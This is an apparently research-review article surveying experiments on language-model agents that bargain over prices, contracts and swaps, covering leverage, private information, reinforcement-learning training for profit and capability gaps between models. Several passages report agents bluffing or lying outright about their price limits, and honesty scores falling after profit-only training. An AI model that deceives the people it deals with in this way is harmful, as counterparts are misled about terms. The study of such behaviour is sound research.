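Shah and colleagues then wrote six scenarios that varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. The strong seller owns a house in high demand, has had a serious buyer visit and is in no hurry. The weak seller has to sell during a recession. The strong buyer is an investor with several similar houses to choose from. The weak buyer lives in an apartment with small children and has no other house to consider. They ran each scenario with and without a description of the house and of recent sales nearby. The table gives the median prices in thousands of dollars.

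| Model and prompt | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Both strong | Both weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with description | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with description | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, without | 232.5 | 232.5 | 231.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 231.0 |
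| GPT-4o-mini, with description | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini, with description | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Strong sellers should get higher prices than weak ones, but they did not in any of the eight comparisons (four models, each with and without the description). Seven comparisons show no difference. For example, GPT-4.1-mini with the description sold for $232,500 in both positions. In the eighth, o4-mini sold for less as a strong seller ($226,300) than as a weak one ($235,000). The buyer's position mattered slightly more, but in no consistent direction. A weak buyer paid more than a strong buyer in two comparisons, less in two and the same in four.

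The description of the house had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4.1-mini's median price by $5,000 to $8,800 in every scenario. The description lists three nearby sales, at $213,300, $233,600 and $239,600, and GPT-4.1-mini may simply have followed the higher two. Its prices could therefore change, but the stories about recessions and small children had little effect on them.

### How the two sides gave ground

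Shah and colleagues also measured how each side moved towards the deal. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers,

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve runs between d − b and d + b, and a sets how abruptly it climbs or falls. They took three measures from it:

- The anchor is d. Shah and colleagues describe it both as the opening offer and as the level around which a side's offers move, but in the formula it is the second.
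- The peak concession rate is the speed at which a side gives ground when it is moving fastest. It is the product of a and b, after rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1.
- Rigidity is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is roughly the number of turns in which the offers change fastest. If a side makes most of its concessions within two turns of a five-turn negotiation, its rigidity is 0.6. A side that concedes steadily throughout scores close to 0.

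With the description of the house, the models tended to give ground faster when strong than when weak, the opposite of what one would expect. As a buyer, o4-mini had its highest peak rate, 0.58, when it was the strong side. Shah and colleagues credit only GPT-4.1-nano with adjusting its rigidity to its leverage, from 0.54 when weak to 0.71 when strong. But without the description, the same model scored 0.74 when weak and 0.24 when strong. This reversal makes it hard to call the adjustment a response to leverage.

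The curve has four adjustable numbers, and negotiations in the equal-sided game lasted only five or six turns on average. With so few offers to fit, a single unusual one can change the estimates a lot, so the prices are better evidence.

### Should the price have moved?

The scenarios partly explain this result. A seller with a firm rival offer of $230,000 would refuse $225,000, but the strong seller's prompt still gave $225,000 as the minimum acceptable price. The strong buyer's alternatives cost "around the same price", so the buyer had no definite offer to use as a threat. Under the outside-option principle, an option worth less than the expected deal should not change the price. But these weak alternatives don't fully explain the result, because the scenarios also changed the time pressure, which should matter even if neither side has an alternative.

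The prompts also gave both the strong and the weak buyer a "target price" of $225,000, which is the seller's limit. Buyers that anchored at that price were therefore following an instruction, though Shah and colleagues treat their anchors as a sign that models ignore leverage. The sellers' prompts differed in more than strength, because only the weak seller's added that its preferred price "remains $240,000". This might explain why o4-mini got more as a weak seller.

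Each side's prompt described only its own situation, so a side could learn of its opponent's advantage only if the opponent mentioned it. Some models claimed advantages they didn't have. In the equal-sided game, o4-mini made up an alternative offer in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for people.

The data in *LLM Rationalis?* don't fully support two of its broader conclusions. One is that people, unlike models, adapt smoothly to the situation. Shah and colleagues report no human results for the six scenarios, so we can't compare how models and people respond to leverage. The other is that better models do not negotiate better, but testing four small models from one company isn't enough to establish this. In *TERMS Bench*, a price-negotiation test of 13 agents, frontier models nearly always reached a deal but differed in how much of the surplus they captured. Zhu and colleagues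 found that frontier agents negotiated about as well as business-school students.

### A seller without competitors

Descriptions in words can have some effect. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated markets called AgoraBench. Its monopoly markets have only one seller, so the buyer can't shop elsewhere. They gave each buyer a score of up to 3 that combines the buyer's surplus share, how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted.

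The monopoly markets also allow deception, so they should be compared with the deceptive markets rather than the plain one. Oh and colleagues tested five older GPT and Gemini models, each with one product and with several, and the buyer's score was lower under monopoly in nine of the ten comparisons. With one product, GPT-4o's score fell from 1.34 to 1.14, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 1.23. The average drop was about 0.11, and most of the individual scores have standard deviations at least that large, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

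A lower score can reflect failed negotiations rather than higher prices. With several products on sale, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal in 94 percent of negotiations in the deceptive market but in only 67 percent under monopoly, even though a buyer with no other seller has less reason to walk away. Either the buyers misjudged their position or the sellers pushed too hard, and either way the monopolist lost sales instead of getting a better price.

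### Outside options in numbers

A model can use an outside option in a calculation if it is stated as a number. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models bargained when both sides knew both reservation prices. On average, each model's deals were within 7 percent of the surplus from the midpoint between those prices. If the seller's limit in the house sale rose from $225,000 to $229,000, a midpoint rule would raise the price from $230,000 to $232,000.

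A limit differs from an outside option. If the house is worth $229,000 to the seller as a home, Nash's solution and Rubinstein's game with patient players both give a price of $232,000. If it is worth $225,000 as a home and a rival has offered $229,000, the outside-option principle leaves the price at $230,000, because the seller already expected more than the rival would pay. Prices near the midpoint therefore show that models respond to limits, but they don't show how models would treat a rival offer.

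In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues have two sides divide a set of items that they value differently. Each side has a numerical outside option, and delay reduces the value of a deal. In self-play, where one model takes both sides, an even split may mean that the copy in the stronger position did not push or that the copy in the weaker position resisted well. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game. They estimate how each model scores against the others and look for an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by sending a different model to negotiate.

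#### Guarding one's own fallback and forgetting the other side's

The simplest way to use an outside option is to refuse any offer that is worse. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, each representing a group. One representative requests a plan, another chooses which of four plans to put to a vote, and all three vote. If anyone votes no, every group gets its fallback payoff.

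In one game, the three groups had fallbacks of 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative, who controlled the ballot, instead offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and every group got its fallback. Another plan would have paid the first group 57 and both other groups more than their fallbacks, but it never reached a vote.

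Ali's main experiment had 120 such votes. In 83 of them, the offer left one group below its fallback, and that group's representative always rejected it. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. This is a perfect record, but the prompt showed each voter its own payoff from the offer next to its fallback.

Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, found frontier models accepting deals that left them worse off than no deal. In early versions of Deng and colleagues' experiment, Gemini sometimes treated its minimum price as a target and compromised on it, so the researchers repeated in the final prompts that the limit was absolute. Even then, about 5 percent of the negotiations in which no price could suit both sides ended in a deal.

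Qwen did much worse as a proposer. Without help, it offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games, although two of the four plans did so and a random choice would have succeeded in about 30. Ali then showed a second copy of the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs. With the same instructions and incentives, this copy offered a plan that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games.

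The comparison helps to distinguish selfishness from a failure to understand the veto. A selfish proposer that understood the veto would have chosen the plan paying 57 in the example, since demanding 77 left it with 41. The count did not make the proposer more generous. It showed which plans could pass, but the proposer still did no better than chance. Ali cautions that the proposer may simply have picked a plan marked "3" without taking the votes into account.

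A fallback protects a group only if the group can block offers that are worse than it. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, each played twice. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group below its fallback. Under a unanimity rule, two offers passed, and both helped every group.

### Overlooking an advantage or declining to use it

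A model that accepts less than it could get may be showing restraint, or it may not have noticed that it could get more. Experiments can distinguish these explanations by changing only what the model knows about its own position. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, using newer models than those in any of the studies above.

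In their game, a seller can adapt a product to one buyer's needs. This costs the seller $8,000 and raises the product's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The adapted product is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, it has no outside option, and the buyer can name a price that the seller may only accept or refuse. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A seller that expects this will not adapt the product, and both sides lose a possible gain.

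When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played without a contract, the seller never adapted the product in 288 games, apparently anticipating a low offer. Human sellers in an earlier laboratory experiment adapted it in 41.5 percent of pairs. Because the models left no adapted products to bargain over, Yao and colleagues asked buyers separately what they would offer for one. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even in versions with all amounts tripled. A seller who accepted $1,000 would lose $7,000 overall, while the buyer would keep $21,000 of the $22,000.

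Both models' prompts included an instruction to maximise profit, which might have explained this. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment without that instruction, the sellers' decisions to adapt did not change, and no buyer became more generous. In this setting, the frontier models recognised their advantage and used it.

The models also took account of what the other side could do instead. Yao and colleagues tested a contract that lets the buyer purchase at $15,000. When the buyer had no other way to buy, every model seller invested in adapting the product. When the buyer could ignore the contract and name its own price, the contract gave the seller no formal protection and no model seller invested, although 67.2 percent of human pairs did under the same terms.

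The hold-up problem is in economics textbooks, so the models could have been repeating a known answer. To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in the first contract so that the buyer would buy the product even without the adaptation. A seller that had only learned that such contracts protect investment would still pay to adapt the product and gain nothing, but none of the 48 sellers did this.

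Smaller models from the same two companies did overlook their advantage. Yao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna act as buyers, who first invested and then offered a price to a program that would accept $500 or more. The models could have earned $137,000 on average. Haiku earned $31,800 less than that and Luna $88,900 less, mostly because they offered more than the program required. From these figures alone, the two models might seem generous.

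Yao and colleagues then stated plainly how the program would react, and Haiku's losses from overpaying fell from $18,400 to zero. Haiku had evidently not noticed its advantage before, since a buyer that overpaid because it wanted to share would have no reason to stop on learning how little the seller would accept. Luna's losses fell by only about half, from $69,500 to $33,800. Its remaining losses could reflect restraint, though a persistent mistake seems more likely when the other side is a pricing program.

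These games last only a few moves, with every payoff stated. In longer negotiations over several issues, a model can understand its position and still not benefit from it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals as a result. They often made concessions on what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Asking agents to state a trade before each offer made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

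## Does a model gain from knowing more than its counterpart?

Cosentino and colleagues' agents did not reliably benefit from knowing what the other side valued, but knowledge of its price limit should be easier to exploit. In economic models of one-sided information, such as William Samuelson's from 1984, the informed side gets most of the surplus if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen tested this prediction on five language models. In all five, the less informed side got more.

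### Ten cheap goods

The models traded groceries and household goods such as rice, salt and soap. For each game, a program drew the seller's reservation price from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a deal was always possible. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00.

Two copies of the same model then played for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. For example, a bid of $2.45 and an ask of $2.42 gave a price of $2.435.

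Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied only who knew the other side's limit. An uninformed player knew only the range the program had drawn that limit from. Each model played 80 games in each of four conditions, and at least 97.5 percent of games ended in a deal. The table gives the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero is an equal split, and −0.41 means the buyer got about 70 percent of the surplus.

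| Model | Both sides informed | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed | Neither informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

Sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's limit, and this is clearest in games where the buyer was uninformed. Compared with games in which neither side was informed, informed sellers earned 15 to 19 percent less of the surplus, and buyers who knew the seller's limit lost 6 to 21 percent of it.

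One game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how this happens. They were trading a six-pack of water that was worth $4.88 to the buyer and $3.03 to the seller. The buyer knew both numbers. The seller knew only that the buyer's limit was between $3.88 and $5.00.

| Round | Informed buyer's bid | Uninformed seller's ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3.50 | $4.75 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $4.40 |
| 3 | $4.10 | $4.10 |

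The seller gained $1.07 and the buyer $0.78. The two sides conceded nearly the same amount, 65 and 60 cents, so the opening offers decided the outcome. The seller opened near the top of the range it had been given, while the buyer opened 47 cents above a floor it knew exactly.

### Why ignorance pays

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency of later offers to stay close to an opening number. The uninformed side opens with an extreme price, and the informed side concedes towards it.

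A simple example may show why the uninformed side would make the more extreme opening offer. Suppose each side opens with the best price the other might conceivably accept, and both then concede at the same pace. If rice costs the seller $1.65 and is worth $2.55 to the buyer, an equal split means a price of $2.10. A seller who knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55. A buyer who knows only the range opens at $1.20, which is below the seller's cost. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the informed seller 25 percent of the surplus. They would meet at $2.10 if both were informed and opened at $1.65 and $2.55, or if neither was and they opened at $1.20 and $3.00.

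This calculation fits the table fairly well, where informed players got between 28 and 42 percent. It is an illustration, and only the models' average opening offers could confirm it. If it is right, informed players go wrong by treating the other side's limit as the limit on their own first demand. An informed seller could open at $3.00, as an uninformed one would, without losing anything.

The prompts may also have encouraged bold openings. When only one side was informed, the other was not told that its opponent knew its limit. In standard theory, an uninformed player knows that it faces an informed one and so has reason to be more careful.

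### Does the result depend on the midpoint rule?

The rules of this game gave the informed side little chance to use its knowledge. In Samuelson's analysis, the informed side wins by making a final offer that the other can only accept or refuse, but neither player could do that here. If both limits are known and both players expect the same price between those limits in the last round, such as $2.10, neither gains by naming a different one. So the result contradicts the prediction less directly than it appears to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers in preliminary experiments and describe the results as qualitatively similar, but give no figures.

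*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. It tested newer models in auctions that also set prices at the midpoint, and the informed side gained. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, who all knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. For all four models, showing only the sellers the exact values and costs raised the sellers' share of the gains, and showing only the buyers lowered it.

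Midpoint pricing alone therefore doesn't make knowing more a disadvantage. These auctions lasted a single round, so nobody could open with an extreme price and concede later. Everyone was also told which side had the exact figures.

Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller alternate offers over a single good. Each knew its own limit and that both limits had been drawn from 20 to 100. The shortest version allowed two messages, an offer and a reply, which makes it an ultimatum game. When the seller made the offer, giving exact information only to the seller raised its gains in all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller's gains unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. A seller who can only accept or refuse has no use for the buyer's limit. (The comparison is with games in which both sides were told that a profitable price existed. The uninformed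 buyer lost that assurance, so its behaviour may have changed as well.)

When both sides had exact information, the player making the single offer took nearly all the surplus. GPT-5.1 sellers received 97.3 percent of it in deals where they made the offer and 0.4 percent in deals where the buyer did. When both sides were told only that a deal was possible, the figures were 68.8 and 27.4 percent. The models were instructed to maximise their own payoff and told that fairness earned nothing extra.

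Longer talks made the division more even for most models. At six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5 percent when they opened and 32.6 percent when the buyer did. Grok 4.7 was an exception, and its sellers got 98.7 and 17.4 percent. Erdogan and colleagues describe this as an advantage of going first, but the opener also made the last possible offer, because the message limits were even and the final message could only be an acceptance or a refusal. GPT-5.1 held out until that last offer in 17 of 30 games with exact information, compared with 5 of 30 without it. In 13 of those 17 games, it demanded more in the last offer than in its previous one.

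Private knowledge about the market may not determine how the surplus is divided either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. When each model played itself, the informed buyer got on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These shares compare developers, so they don't measure how much the buyer gained from knowing the demand. The announced patience of the two sides affected the division far more than anything else in the design.

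### When everyone knows everything

Information that helps one side can still make the group worse off. In their main auction experiment, Erdogan and colleagues compared markets where everyone saw only the rankings with markets where everyone saw the exact values and costs. Each participant submitted one price without seeing the others'. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, until it reached a pair whose bid was below the ask. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain participants achieved.

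| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact information lowered the total gains from trade for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and the matched pairs could have produced over 99 percent of the possible gains. The lost gains came from pairs that failed to trade because the buyer's bid was below the seller's asking price. Sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

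Suppose an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 (invented figures). If they see only rankings, the seller might ask 55 and the buyer might bid 65, each for fear of losing the trade, and they trade at 60. Once both see the 40-point gap, the seller asks 70 and the buyer bids 50. Each offer would give the other side a profit of 10, but the ask is above the bid, so they don't trade and neither earns anything. The damage was greatest in the markets where even the least profitable pair had a lot to gain.

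Full information did no such harm in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where at least 98.8 percent of the games with full information ended in a deal. The models had six rounds to correct an excessive demand, while the auction gave them one. A second round can save a deal when both sides have asked for too much, but it also gives an informed player time to concede towards an uninformed player's opening offer.

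Knowing the other side's exact values helps more when good trades are hard to find. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by having two agents swap goods that they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, knowing the other side's exact values instead of only its ranking of the goods raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 percent. GPT-6 Sol was already finding nearly the best swap, so the exact values mostly helped each agent claim more of the gains. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points while the first agent's fell by 22.5. With ten kinds of goods, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

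### Bluffing about the limit

An informed player can also use its knowledge to mislead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each conversation along with both players' limits and had it rate the informed player's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the player lied outright about its limit, 1 that it made a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 that it withheld information without misleading. Informed players averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 in all five models. GPT-5.2 also rated how readily uninformed players believed unverifiable claims, with 2 as neutral, and these ratings averaged between 2.25 and 2.69.

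The informed buyer in the water game scored 1. It had told the seller that most stores sold the same pack for well under $4, but its prompt listed the market price as $4.88. In a game where neither side was informed, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, although its actual limit was $1.32. It sold at $2.30 and took 74 percent of the surplus. The buyer can't check such a claim, just as subjects can't easily check a ruler's report of how much of a shared resource is left.

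A bluff can also prevent a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' games, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected a bid of 25, claiming it was below its cost, though it had correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private explanation. The GPT-5.1 buyer concluded in its private explanation that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and raised its bid only to 26. The seller refused that too, although both would have gained from the sale.

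It is unclear whether bluffing helps the informed side on average. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the informed side did not benefit from its dishonesty, since it ended up with less than half the surplus. But they had no honest informed players for comparison, and the informed side might have done even worse without bluffing. Their comparison across models can't settle the question either, because when a model plays both roles, its two copies always average about half the surplus, however much they lie.

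Games between different models avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues found that, in their business-school cases, the model that lied more than its opponent tended to get a larger share. This doesn't prove that lying won the larger share, because the same models may also have bargained harder. Grok 4 also got competitive results with a lie rate of only about 11 percent, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

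### Training for profit

Developers can train a model to bargain better with reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and the behaviour that earns the most reward becomes more likely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using two training methods. The reward was the model's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no bonus or penalty for honesty.

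They first trained a buyer against an untrained seller whose limit it knew. The average price fell by about 45 percent of the surplus, compared with 12 to 31 percent in the other information conditions, so the buyer had apparently learned to make some use of what it knew. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35 points.

Sellers trained in the mirror-image game raised the price by 35 percent of the surplus with one method and 47 percent with the other. Their honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points. They raised prices at least as much when neither side knew the other's limit, so they had learned to bargain harder in general. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyer lost money. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 and 28 percentage points, and when a negotiation fails, neither side gets any of the surplus.

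The researchers then trained a single model in both roles by having it play itself. The model improved more as a seller than as a buyer. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, and fewer games ended in a deal. Total gains fell by 4 to 14 percent of the available surplus when the trained model played the seller or both roles and at least one limit was hidden.

Honesty scores may have fallen partly because the offers became tougher, since the judge saw the prices as well as the words. In a sale of salt worth $6.17 to the buyer, the untrained seller spoke of a fair price, asked $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty. After joint training, the seller again spoke of a fair price, in almost the same words, but asked $7.00 and scored 0. That sale went through at $6.50, more than the salt was worth to the buyer.

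A second experiment gives a clearer example of a learned bluff. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger Qwen model to buy goods listed on Amazon. Training raised its average share of the surplus in completed deals from 24 to 84 percent. For one bottle of cologne, the buyer could spend up to $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, said that $56 was its maximum and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, later claimed that it could go no higher than $30, and paid $30. Liu and colleagues did not score honesty, so we don't know how often the trained buyer bluffed.

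Training a model for profit does not always reduce the combined gain of buyer and seller. Liu and colleagues' buyer reached a deal in 92 percent of its test negotiations, up from 73 percent before training. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. They used two training rates at every size. At the lower rate, the two largest sellers gained almost entirely at the buyer's expense, and the combined gain did not change detectably. At three times that rate, buyers lost about half of what these two sellers gained, so the combined gain rose.

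These totals cover only negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, so they leave out the kind of loss that hurt both sides in *Used Car Salesbots?*. The contracts also had terms that mattered more to one side than the other, so a side could concede on one term in exchange for a larger gain on another, whereas a higher price for salt only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Tabacof and Joglekar also deducted 0.3 points for every failed negotiation, which gave their sellers a stronger reason to settle than a reward of zero would have.

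## Do more capable models take a larger share from weaker ones?

Developers already sell models of different capability, so a user who wants a tougher negotiator can buy access to one instead of training it. When both sides of a deal use agents, having the more capable model may work like any other bargaining advantage.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used each interview to write a prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the employees could not step in or approve anything.

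Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, with employees meeting to hand over the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

### The cost of a weaker agent

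In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets. On average, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Because these effects are averages, they are better compared with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12. A weaker agent cost sellers about 13 percent of the mean price and buyers about 12 percent.

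These two effects nearly cancel if everyone upgrades. Replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents, so a better agent mostly moves money away from people who don't have one. The extra deals Opus users made may also be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 195 each, and the real all-Opus market had slightly fewer.

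Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the pairs traded different goods. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid only $2.45 more, so the difference in goods probably explains over half of the $5.55 gap. Even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue. Anthropic cautions that Opus may have found better opportunities rather than negotiated better prices.

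For one item, a lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked $60 and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices differed by $20, which was two-thirds of the $30 difference in sale prices.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. (If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent's good sales and good purchases would cancel out in this average.)

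Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With a sample this small, a standard statistical test would detect a preference for Opus only if at least 20 people had shared it. The disadvantage of having Haiku was evidently not obvious, even to people who saw the results side by side, though some may have sensed it.

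Telling the agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who had asked for an aggressive agent sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent did not pay less either.

### Swapping books instead of selling them

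Unlike a higher price, a swap can leave both people better off. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees each brought a book they wanted to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade with the others. They also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check how well the agent represented them.

Anthropic's experiment involved 201 employees in six offices, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much. This comparison has a firmer basis than *Project Deal*, which had only four markets, because Anthropic re-ran every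 trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

Anthropic concludes that the market as a whole fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what their owners wanted, and less because of how they traded. When the agents ranked ten books, they put 61 percent of pairs in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute interview, but an agent could still bargain well and end up with the wrong book. A better negotiator can't recover much of this loss unless it also learns more from the interview.

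### Creating a gain and capturing it

Unlike Anthropic's two experiments, Liang and Xu's study has a theoretical benchmark for how much the agents could have gained. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller take turns offering a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. The seller makes the product for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely.

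Suppose demand is high and follows a bell curve with Liang and Xu's standard deviation of 10 units. The best order is then 80 units. On average, the buyer sells about 76 of them, because demand sometimes falls short, and earns about 4,560. Producing the 80 units costs 2,400, so the contract creates a surplus of about 2,160, and the payment determines how the two sides divide it.

The quantity can also be wrong. If the buyer orders 80 units when demand is low, it can expect to sell only 40 and earn 2,400, which is what the 80 units cost to make. The contract then creates no surplus, and any payment other than 2,400 leaves one side with a loss.

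Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for itself given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. A high-demand buyer wants to pass for a low-demand one, so the seller has to offer terms that reveal which type the buyer is. When the buyer goes first, the two sides agree at once. When the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. Bargaining in this equilibrium lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

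The prompts included all the figures the agents needed to calculate this, but did not explain the strategy. They also included an instruction to reject any contract that would lose the agent money. Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of three companies. These results are averages from self-play.

| Models | Share of possible surplus created | Rounds to agreement | Share left after discounting for delay | Contracts with a loss for one side |
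| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | – |

More capable models created more value and almost never signed a losing contract. Liang and Xu attribute about 66 percent of the variation in value created to capability, counting only the variation their design produced.

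"Capability" here may largely mean the ability to reason before answering. Two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, are not reasoning models and created 84.6 and 89.8 percent, respectively, of the possible surplus. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason and created 98.7 percent, as much as the flagships. So the low baseline average comes entirely from the two models without reasoning.

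The flagships also took longer to agree, which cancelled their advantage when profits were discounted for delay. The prompts included a discount factor for each side, between 0.4 and 0.9. For a side with a factor of 0.4, a profit agreed in the third round is worth 16 percent of the same profit in the first. After discounting, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.2 (79.3 percent against 76.9), and Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, kept only 50.8 percent. In practice, a round between two agents takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

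### Why patience explains so much

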